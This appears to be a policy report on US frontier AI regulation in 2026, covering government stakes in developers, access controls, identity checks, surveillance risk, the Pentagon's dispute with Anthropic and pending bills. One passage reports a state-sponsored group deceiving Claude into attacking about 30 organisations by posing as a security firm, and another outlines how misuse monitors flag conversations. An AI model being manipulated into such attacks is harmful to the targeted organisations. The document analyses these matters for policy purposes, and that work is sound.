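Rivalry with China can lead officials to favour a few national champions, but China has spread its own money widely, even though its government has far more control over companies than Washington does. The Congressional Research Service cites a finding that among Chinese AI firms with both state and private venture funding, 71% received the state money first. If control over companies made governments want few sellers, China should have been the first to limit their number.

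American antitrust enforcement is further evidence against the premise, since a government that wanted to keep a few large AI companies would have little reason to seek limits on Google. The Justice Department sued Google over its dominance of internet search in 2020, during Trump's first term, and continued the case in his second. In September 2025 the judge barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine and its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors.

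The best economic reason for a government to want few sellers is that higher prices can move money from foreign buyers to domestic owners, even if none of it reaches the treasury. When one of the three firms in the example market leaves, the industry's total profit rises by $24.7 billion and buyers lose $28.8 billion. If all the owners are American and foreigners bear more than about 14% of the buyers' loss, the United States as a whole gains. Countries have long tolerated export cartels for this reason. The strategy would work less well in AI, because foreign customers who face high American prices can switch to Chinese open-weight models for much of their work.

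A particular official could still prefer a small number of companies that are easy to deal with. But the administration has been divided on ownership from the start. David Sacks warned in June that public stakes would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Trump praised the idea of public stakes on the same day.

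### Why developers may distrust the bargain

In the example market, each firm makes $3.1 billion a year if there are three firms and $17 billion if there are two. In principle, a firm could therefore give the government more than 80% of its shares and still be better off, provided the government kept the third firm out.

No government can reliably promise to delay a firm's competitors. A court would not enforce such an understanding, and the next president could ignore it. A firm that has given up half its shares keeps $8.5 billion a year if it has one competitor and $1.6 billion if it has two. It cannot get the shares back if the protection ends.

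A government cannot bind itself not to ask for more later. Trump's regret about the size of the Intel stake suggests that further demands might follow a successful 5% deal. The Next Web suggests that OpenAI's offer is a hedge against something like Sanders's bill. If so, the hedge could easily fail, because a 5% deal would create the fund, the managers and the legal arrangements that a later Congress would need to take 50%. According to Semafor, executives at Microsoft and Meta had responded coldly to the idea by mid-June, which counts against the theory that large developers are eager to trade shares for protection.

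Fear that the government will later demand a stake can nevertheless help incumbents, because it can deter investors who have not yet spent their money. Suppose a new developer needs $8 billion before its first sale and then makes $3.1 billion a year, so that its investors recover their money in about 2.6 years. Under Sanders's bill, the fund would take half the company within 90 days of its reaching $200 million in sales, and recovery would take about 5.1 years. Established developers would lose half their shares too, but they would probably carry on because they have already trained their models. The bill instructs its commissioners to promote fair competition, but the tax could discourage investment in new competitors.

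## What governments learn through access controls

Officials who control access to AI can ask for information as well as money. People use "surveillance" to mean three ways of getting that information: inspecting a model, watching its users, and using AI to watch the population.

Inspecting a model means testing what it can do. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that the testing agreements of May 2026 provide for this, although officials were not blocking releases. Testers may learn that a model can write working attack code, but they learn nothing about its customers because it doesn't have any yet.

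A government can watch AI users by finding out who has a model and perhaps what they ask it. It can also use AI to watch the population, including people who have never used a chatbot, by analysing records such as phone locations and camera footage. For this second kind of surveillance, it needs the data and a model of its own, but it does not need to control anyone else's access to AI.

| Measure | What officials can learn from it | What it does not tell them |
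|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The model's abilities and weaknesses | Who will use it |
| Approving customers | Which organisations have the model | What their staff ask it |
| Banning foreign users | Little directly, but the developer must learn each user's nationality | Users' conversations |
| Licensing chips for rented computing | Which companies rent a lot of it | What a person types into a chatbot |
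| Buying AI for government use | Patterns in data the government already has or can buy | Anything missing from those data |

### The customer list for GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited the GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request and told officials which companies, about 20 in all, were taking part. Officials are not known to have received any other information about users. OpenAI described no public application process or new identity check. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* describes officials giving feedback on the list, but neither OpenAI nor the government disclosed how it judged companies.

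OpenAI itself can learn far more. Its software checks the model's answers for cyber and biological misuse as the model writes them. If the software detects a possible violation, it may pause the answer while a larger model reads the conversation. That can lead to a review of other conversations on the same account.

Nothing public indicates that officials saw any of these conversations. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, officials generally need a warrant to get the contents of a customer's messages and at least a subpoena to get a name or payment details. A company can disclose information without either in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Courts have not settled how fully the law covers chatbots.

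Officials were using these powers long before they asked for a customer list. OpenAI reported that governments requested user data 71 times in the second half of 2024, and that it gave them information from 132 accounts. Officials are therefore more likely to read a person's conversations through a warrant than through the GPT-5.6 preview. But they did learn from the preview which companies were about to get a better model than their competitors had, and that information is commercially valuable.

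### Why a nationality rule creates identity checks

The June order barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It did not require Anthropic to provide a list of users, but Anthropic could have kept serving Americans only if it had known which users were American. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters on 30 June 2026 that Anthropic shut both models to everyone because it had no way to verify nationality in real time.

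The information that online companies usually hold is little help in establishing a user's citizenship. An internet address shows roughly where a device is, and a payment card shows which bank issued it. Neither distinguishes an American on holiday in Paris from a Parisian, or a French student in Boston from her American room-mate. Most American driving licences don't prove citizenship either, and only about half of Americans have a passport.

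If 10 million people were using the two models, Anthropic would have had to check about 1,850 people a second to finish in the roughly 90 minutes it had. Money would have been a smaller problem. Stripe, a payments company, has charged $1.50 to check an identity document online, or $15 million for 10 million people. If 95% of the users were American, 9.5 million Americans would have had to show a document so that Anthropic could exclude 500,000 foreigners.

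The order also gave other companies a reason to prepare for similar orders. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. A developer that can sort its users by nationality would lose only some of its sales under such an order, so it might start collecting passports without being asked.

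Two weeks later the government avoided the problem by approving organisations. According to Mayer Brown, the government's second letter exempted foreign employees of both Anthropic and its trusted partners. An approved power company could therefore use Mythos 5 without sorting its staff by nationality. This is better for employees' privacy, but it gives officials a list of organisations and the power to decide which ones are on it.

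Thomas and colleagues report that Anthropic also agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. How much officials learn about users depends on what counts as malicious and whether the reports include names. Reporting a student who asked an odd question about viruses would be much harder to justify than reporting an attack on a hospital.

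### Identity checks for cyber and biology work

Developers had already started checking identities for their own reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through its API. Each person's document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for people to open a new account after OpenAI had closed theirs.

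In February 2026 OpenAI started a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals who do security work can verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a company can request access for its whole team. In August 2025 OpenAI announced a biology programme that offers vetted life-science organisations a less restricted model. OpenAI considers the purpose of the work and the applicant's safety and security controls, because proof of identity doesn't establish that someone has a good reason to modify a virus. Anthropic has controlled access to Mythos mainly by approving organisations.

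An attack in 2025 shows why developers want to know who their users are. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, after persuading the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the targets and contacted the authorities. Checking with the supposed employer might have exposed the lie, but such checks would not stop every state-sponsored group, since a government can forge documents or take over a real firm's account.

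Monitoring a whole account can also help tell an attacker from a security researcher, since both may ask the same question. OpenAI says looking across conversations makes it easier to distinguish persistent malicious behaviour from legitimate work.

Monitoring a smaller group flags fewer innocent users. Suppose 100 of a model's 10 million users are attackers, and a monitoring system flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is an attacker. Now suppose the developer offers the dangerous functions only to 20,000 verified professionals, of whom 10 are attackers. The same system flags 9 attackers and about 20 innocent people. Checking identities for a few dangerous functions can therefore be less intrusive overall than monitoring everyone for misuse.

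OpenAI is also working with business customers on ways to detect misuse while preserving privacy, and on safety controls that customers run themselves. A bank could then look for misuse by its own staff without sending their conversations to anyone for review.

### The rule on remote access to chips

For years, companies could legally get around American limits on chip sales by renting the chips instead. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department did not count remote use as an export, so a data centre in a third country could let a Chinese company use chips that the company could not have bought. A new rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions in this way.

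Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under American export rules, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, so it cannot protect itself by not asking.

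The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Data centres that share work as one system must combine their totals.

Suppose a Singapore start-up rents 500 H200s. A company in Shanghai owns it through a Cayman Islands holding company, so the start-up counts as Chinese, but its 500 chips are below the threshold. If another Chinese-owned customer rents 300 more, the data centre crosses the threshold, assuming the rule counts such customers together, as its wording suggests.

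A cloud company therefore has to find out where each large customer is headquartered, who ultimately owns it and how much computing it uses. It has to keep checking, because the rule also covers data centres that start serving such customers after receiving their chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's demand for "robust due diligence" on customers, including indirect ownership.

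Sometimes the company will also need to know what the customer is doing. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) notes an exemption for systems that recommend products or posts on shopping and social media sites. A data centre that relies on the exemption needs some evidence that its customer is running such a system. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-headquartered companies are exempt if officials receive monthly reports, so the government gets information even from trade that needs no licence.

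*U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* (Rapa and Evans, 2024) describes a Biden administration plan to make American cloud companies and their foreign resellers check customers and report to officials. The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when Biden left office. In early 2026, the Trump administration made licences for some chip sales to China conditional on the buyers screening their own remote users, according to Morgan Lewis (2026).

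The 2024 plan would have covered any foreigner opening a cloud account. The November rule covers only companies that use hundreds of powerful chips. Officials learn a good deal from it about the Chinese AI industry and almost nothing about individuals.

### The comparison with banks

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, so their experience gives some idea of what wider checks on AI users might cost and achieve. An American bank must collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number. It must report cash transactions above $10,000 and any activity it finds suspicious, and may not tell the customer about a suspicious activity report. No judge approves these reports. In fiscal year 2023, financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions.

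In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported on a survey of staff at six law enforcement agencies. About 72% had used reports from banks between 2015 and 2018 to investigate crimes including drug trafficking, fraud and terrorism.

The cost per useful report seems high. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that they spent $2.4 billion on anti-money-laundering work in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of them. If that rate applied to all 640,000, the banks spent roughly $94,000 for each report that led to a follow-up. This figure probably overstates the cost per useful report, because investigators can search the database of reports without telling the bank, and the money also paid for other checks.

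The Government Accountability Office looked at 11 banks and found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Identity checks on AI users would probably also take a larger share of small developers' budgets, since a developer has to build the system however few customers it has.

The purposes of the bank reports have also grown. Congress passed the original law in 1970 mainly to fight tax evasion and organised crime, and added terrorism in 2001. Each extension had a serious justification and was easier to make because the system already existed. AI companies could face similar pressure once they hold verified names, and their records are more revealing than a bank's. A payment to a clinic suggests that someone is ill, while a chatbot conversation may describe the illness, the strain on the person's marriage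 and how they plan to deal with both.

No federal access control of 2026 is known to require regular reports on ordinary users. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned AI surveillance of the population more directly than any access control did. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court record. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

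That week, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Amodei replied that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by mass surveillance. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of a million phones. If an analyst needs an hour to work out what one phone reveals about its owner, the whole set would take one person about 500 years of full-time work. The shortage of analysts has protected most people's privacy in such data. AI agents remove that protection without any change in the law, so a promise to do only what is lawful does not rule out such analysis.

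In March Hegseth designated Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. An official memo gave three main reasons: Anthropic's refusal, its ability to change the model, and an episode in which one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic said the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

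The designation rested on two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under one of them. On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that any replacement supplier would face the same choice between agreeing and being labelled a threat.

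On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. There was no public sign of a decision by early December.

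The record shows that the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove a ban on mass surveillance, but not that it planned to conduct such surveillance. Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and the two soon added a clause prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. This suggests the Pentagon objected less to the limit than to a supplier's power to interpret and enforce it.

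### Whether officials want access controls in order to watch people

The events of 2026 provide little evidence that governments sought access controls for surveillance and used safety as a pretext. A government that wanted to watch AI users would want them to keep using AI, but the June order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. The GPT-5.6 list included only about 20 companies. Officials said the controls were meant to prevent cyberattacks and keep technology from foreign armed forces, and the information they asked for mostly fits those purposes.

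Stated purposes are weak evidence of officials' motives, since an official with a worse motive would state the same ones. But officials who want to watch Americans have easier methods that don't require conflict with the country's leading AI companies. They can buy data, get a warrant or use AI on records the government already holds.

The concern about what access controls make possible is better founded. Once a developer has verified its users' names and kept their conversations, a later government can demand both for a purpose nobody mentioned when the checks began. Access controls can also make it harder for a company to refuse, because a developer that needs official goodwill to release its next model may hesitate to reject the Pentagon's terms or fight a broad demand for data in court. No public evidence connects the June order with Anthropic's refusal in February, but other developers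 could see that Anthropic had to switch off its two newest models a few months after refusing.

Civil liberties groups also object to the controls on free-speech grounds. In *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, Combs quotes John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE, who calls AI a "powerful expressive technology" and the controls a "power grab". If officials decide who may use the best tool for writing and research, they can affect what people say even without reading their conversations.

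### Few providers, and models that escape

Governments can watch people more easily when a few companies hold most of the records. In 2013 the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a programme through which the National Security Agency obtained communications from nine American internet companies. According to a 2011 court opinion, the agency collected more than 250 million internet communications a year under the same law, about 91% of them from such companies. The agency could legally target only foreigners abroad, but it also collected messages from Americans in contact with them.

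Those companies were large enough that nobody had to license them first. AI is similarly concentrated. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86% of companies' API spending, so a government could reach most of that business through demands on two legal departments. If there were fifty developers instead, officials would have to find the right one, deal with fifty sets of records and persuade many more people to keep quiet. A rule that drives smaller developers out of the market therefore makes surveillance easier, even if nobody intended that.

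As a customer, though, a government is better off with many suppliers. By May 2026, seven other companies had agreements to provide AI technology for the Pentagon's classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner, so the Pentagon could manage without Anthropic.

Access controls reveal much less about people who use open-weight models. Somebody who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer needs no account, and the developer receives no record of what they ask. A hosting company may keep records, but users can choose among many hosts in different countries. The chip rule would reveal a large Chinese-owned customer that rented hundreds of chips to run such a model, but not a person using Meta's Muse Spark Open on two desktop computers.

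An earlier control left the same gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed models, but not open ones (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Restricting parameters that anyone can already download would have achieved little. The Trump administration never enforced the control and formally withdrew it in the November rule.

An attacker can switch to an open model whenever one is good enough for the attack, so identity checks on closed models will mostly collect information about people who have no reason to hide. The checks are most useful where closed models are well ahead, as Anthropic says Mythos 5 was at exploiting software weaknesses. They lose their value as open models catch up, but the names and documents that companies have already collected will still exist.

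## How to judge a particular rule

An audit, a fee or a review before release can make AI safer, protect incumbents, raise government revenue, or do all three. Outsiders can rarely establish why officials or companies want a rule, but anyone can read it and work out who would bear its costs. Six questions can help readers judge a rule this way.

1. Does the burden follow the risk of the model or the size of the company?
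2. Could a capable entrant comply, and how soon?
3. Are the criteria public, and can a developer appeal?
4. Does any fee match the regulator's costs, and who keeps the money?
5. Do officials get only the user data that the stated purpose requires?
6. Would a less restrictive rule work as well?

### What the answers can show

A rule aimed at risk would cover a ten-person company whose model can write working attack code, but not a large company whose model can't. Legislators can't easily measure risk, so they often go by the amount of computing used in training. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that as long as bigger training runs reliably produced more capable models, a computing threshold picked out the riskiest models and put the burden on the companies best able to bear it. If developers find other ways to improve their models, the threshold stops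 tracking risk.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many early thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier. He estimates that algorithms improve by about 400% a year. If that means a fivefold gain, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 4 × 10²⁴ two years later. Meanwhile, cheaper computing pushes more ordinary models past the threshold, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones at the same time, usually because the rule is out of date rather than because it was designed to hurt small firms.

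For the second question, it helps to imagine a company with good researchers and enough money to train a frontier model, but no product on sale. It can hire lawyers and pay for an audit, but it can't buy a two-year safety record, and a long review would hurt it more than a company that can keep selling an older model. Requirements that money can't quickly satisfy are the most likely to protect incumbents, but they may also be necessary. For example, a rule might require enough security to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model. If the new company can't provide that security, the rule is meant to keep its model off the market.

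Public criteria help only if they are specific enough that two reviewers with the same test results would have to reach the same decision. A published rule that lets a regulator refuse anything "too dangerous" doesn't ensure that. Secret or vague criteria make favours possible, but they aren't evidence that anyone has granted one.

A fee that covers costs and stays with the regulator brings the treasury nothing, but it gives the regulator some reason to grow. If the treasury keeps the money, legislators have a reason to raise the fee. A government that charges no fee may still take something else of value from companies, such as shares or computing power.

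A useful test for rules that involve user data is whether they would still work if officials never received a name. A requirement to test a model's ability to attack software would still work, but a ban on foreign users would not, because somebody has to check nationality. Strict limits on data are reassuring for now, but a later legislature may loosen them.

The sixth question is the most informative and the hardest to answer, because it requires estimating what a milder rule would achieve. If a milder rule would clearly work as well, the extra restriction needs another explanation, such as market protection or careless drafting.

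A rule can also do well on all six questions because it does very little. The questions test for market protection and revenue-raising, so a rule that passes them may still leave the public in danger.

### Five rules compared

Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in public draft in early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act from July. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service.

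Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with California's SB 53 and the White House's voluntary framework of August 2026. It cites the July version of the FRONTIER Act in places, and the revised version may differ.

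| Question | SB 53 | August framework | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the burden? | Computing, then revenue | Capability and security risk, loosely defined | Computing, then spending on AI (July version) | Advanced models | Frontier models |
| What must an entrant wait for? | Nothing | A review of up to 30 days, if it takes part | Nothing, unless officials block the model | Approval | Government tests |
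| Who sets the standard? | The developer, in a published framework | Officials, in secret | No binding federal safety standards | The government decides on approval | The government |
| Fee, and who does the checking | No fee; the developer | No known fee; federal officials | No reported fee; private verifiers | No reported fee; private verifiers | No reported fee; government evaluators |
| What do officials learn? | Incidents and summaries of risk | The model's abilities and its first customers | Verifiers' findings | Verifiers' findings | Incidents, and whatever evaluators inside the company see |
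| Next less restrictive rule | Incident reports alone | The same review under public rules | Audits without a power to block | A power to block without prior approval | Outside testing without staff inside the company |

SB 53 shows little sign of protecting incumbents or raising money. But it is also the least demanding of the five, since each company decides how strict its own framework will be, so its good answers count only modestly in its favor.

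The August framework does worst on the third question, because its criteria are secret and the order behind it gives developers no right to sue. Publishing everything except the test questions would probably work just as well.

Which developers a rule covers can depend heavily on how it measures size, as the FRONTIER Act shows. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June, covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill based its higher tiers on what a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI development over 36 months, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A start-up that spends $3 billion on training before it has any sales would escape most duties under a revenue test but could count as a large developer under a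 spending test. Spending tracks risk better than revenue does, but a spending test burdens the start-up when it is least able to pay.

One supporter, quoted by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, said the spending test would spare "smaller innovators" from red tape. This is true of companies that build small models, but much less true of the few that might become a third or fourth frontier developer.

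The July bill also exempted assessment reports from public requests under the Freedom of Information Act, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. The exemption would keep the reports from attackers and competitors, but also from anyone trying to find out whether verifiers were treating one developer more leniently than another. Publishing a short summary of each decision would solve much of this problem.

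The MONITOR Act carries the greatest risk of keeping entrants out, because a company with one model has nothing to sell until that model is approved. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That could be an improvement even for critics of licensing, because a statute can set public criteria and a deadline, and courts can usually review a federal agency's refusal unless Congress says otherwise. A developer facing an unwritten request has none of these protections. Schiff (2026) argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that Congress should require independent monitors at every company. Voluntary monitoring would cover only the companies that agreed to it.

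Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The sponsors promised "due process" along with emergency powers and civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Embedded evaluators could see trade secrets and customers' conversations as well as test scores, so the limits on what they may copy and pass on matter more here than in the other bills.

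The SAFE AI Act would also let officials require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Whether such a limit protected the leader would depend on its form. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and a follower scores 80. If the limit is 20% a year and both grow that fast, they reach about 173 and 138 after three years, and the follower never catches up. If officials instead set a ceiling of 120 for everyone in the first year, the leader can grow just as much that year as under the 20% limit, but the follower may draw level.

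Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would take effect after 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately. The delay would give entrants time to prepare but leave the public without most of the protection until then.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". The July FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, so an entrant would have had fewer sets of rules to follow.

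### Who would pay for the checking

Hashim and colleagues mention no fee in any of the three bills, but somebody has to pay for the evaluations. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, developers would presumably pay the private verifiers, so most of the cost would not appear in the federal budget. The SAFE AI Act relies on government staff. If the government assigned 20 evaluators to each of seven companies, at $300,000 a year per evaluator, the total would be $42 million a year, which Congress could take from general taxation or charge to developers.

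A charge of that size would hardly affect competition among frontier developers. The points to check in any fee clause are whether it caps the total, how it divides the total among developers, and whether it lets the regulator spend the money on anything else.

Underfunding a regulator is also a danger. An essay on the July bill states its main complaint in its title, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. The bill required the government to license verifiers, so an understaffed office could leave developers waiting for a licensed verifier to assess them, a delay that large developers would withstand more easily than small ones.

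### Size thresholds

A rule can also measure a company's size by its number of users, instead of by revenue, spending or computing. A draft statute by Ball sets the threshold at an average of 25 million American users a month over the previous year, including the users of affiliated companies. This exempts most start-ups and is fairly easy to check. But it would miss a company that sells a dangerous model to a thousand customers, and it could cover a popular but harmless chatbot.

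Deciding who a rule covers by both the model and the company's revenue works better than using either alone. A law could apply cheap duties, such as reporting incidents, to every model above a capability or computing threshold, and reserve expensive ones for companies that also have large revenue. There is no good reason to exempt anyone whose model has the most dangerous capabilities. The government could instead pay for small developers' tests, which would keep the safety requirement and remove most of its effect on market entry.

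Ball would regulate companies instead of models. Developers now update models almost weekly, so it is hard to say when one model ends and the next begins. Regulating the company also covers its security, its research practices and the models it uses only internally. But someone still has to decide which companies to regulate, and any measure of size raises the same problems.

### Private certifying bodies

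Ball's main proposal is a voluntary system of private certification. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and receive protection from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) over what customers do with its models. Ball wrote this in 2025, before OpenAI hired him.

Several certifying bodies could try different methods and compete on cost, and a developer that disliked all of them could opt out and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits. Ball adds that developers could share safety information through a certifying body when exchanging it directly might break antitrust law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) makes a similar case for private verifiers, describing them as more agile than a federal regulator.

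Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom", and government oversight would help if officials withdrew authorisation from lax certifiers. But a government that authorises only three certifiers would find it hard to drop one just before a major release.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how inaccurate audits can be when factories choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks found 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and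 the plants reduced their pollution.

AI legislators could copy the common fund and the rechecks. Random assignment would be harder with only a handful of developers and perhaps equally few qualified auditors. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model might escape its developer's control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI blueprint for federal law because its audits and severe-risk evaluations relied on methods that do not yet exist. If nobody knows what a good audit is, honest auditors can disagree widely, and a developer can pick the one whose opinion suits it.

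Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A rush to hire the few qualified firms could leave a newcomer with a bad auditor or none.

The liability protection in Ball's plan could also favour large companies. Suppose certification costs $50 million a year and saves a developer 1% of its revenue in expected claims. A company with $40 billion in revenue saves $400 million, so it gets certified. A company with $600 million in revenue saves only $6 million, so it does not, and its customers may then take the missing certificate as a warning. Scaling the certifier's charge to revenue would reduce this effect, but people harmed by misuse would still lose the chance of compensation from a certified developer.

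The July FRONTIER Act used private bodies differently. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group that supported the bill, a licensed verifier would judge whether each "very large" developer's framework was adequate. Each "large" developer would also need an auditor to certify that it followed its own framework. Developers could not opt out of assessment. The bill gave verifiers broad legal immunity, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Immunity may persuade more firms to become verifiers, but it also removes a reason to do the work carefully.

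### Fee caps, courts and expiry dates

A cap stops a regulator's total fees from growing without limit. If legislators set it too low, developers may lose more from slow reviews than they save in fees. Suppose a cap saves three firms a total of $10 million a year but leaves the regulator so short of staff that each review takes ten days longer. In the example market, a firm with only one model to sell loses about $300 million in those ten days. A better cap would rise with the number of reviews, and any further increase would require a new vote.

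Judicial review protects developers against favouritism and mistakes, but courts are slow compared with AI development. The government withdrew its June restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days, before any court had decided whether they were legal. But if officials must win in court before they block a model, as Anthropic's draft bill required, a dangerous model stays on sale during the case.

A compromise is to let officials block a model at once but make them justify the order to a judge within, say, ten days. If they wrongly block the only model of one of the three firms for ten days, the firm loses about $0.3 billion and buyers lose about $0.8 billion. If the model could do $100 billion of damage in that time, the block is worth its $1.1 billion cost when the chance of that damage is above about 1.1%. The judge would need technical help, and might still defer to any official who cited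 national security.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule after they have seen its effects, though they may still renew it. Congress attached expiry dates to Section 702, the law behind the PRISM surveillance programme, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The National Security Agency had once used another power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress let that one lapse in March 2020.

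Incumbents that have already paid to comply with a rule may lobby to renew it, and a useful safety rule may expire because Congress is busy or divided. Investors also dislike not knowing which rules will apply in five years. Legislators could reduce these problems by requiring, before each renewal vote, a public report on how many developers had applied, how long they had waited and how many had given up.

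### When a rule that protects incumbents is worth having

Suppose a rule costs each of the three firms in the example market $120 million a year, and each already has fixed costs of $11 billion. The third firm leaves, the price rises by a third and buyers lose about $28.8 billion a year. Suppose the rule also makes less likely a disaster that would cost the public $1 trillion. Buyers and potential victims together break even when

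reduction in the yearly chance × $1 trillion = $28.8 billion

The rule must therefore lower the yearly chance by about 2.9 percentage points. This figure counts only the public's loss. The two remaining firms gain, and the industry's combined profit rises by $27.4 billion, so the net loss to everyone is only about $1.3 billion.

| Cost of the disaster | Break-even reduction, ignoring firms' profits | Break-even reduction, counting firms' profits |
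|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 28.8 points | 1.3 points |
| $1 trillion | 2.9 points | 0.13 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.29 points | 0.013 points |

In the right-hand column, a dollar for an AI company's shareholders counts the same as a dollar for its customers. The middle column suits readers who reject that weighting, and it is the harder test for the rule.

A rule can pass even the harder test. If it lowers the yearly chance of the $1 trillion disaster from 5% to 1%, expected damage falls by $40 billion a year and the public is $11.2 billion better off after allowing for higher prices. This holds even if the two surviving firms wrote the rule to get rid of their competitor. Carpenter and Moss would call that weak capture, because the public is better off with the rule than without it.

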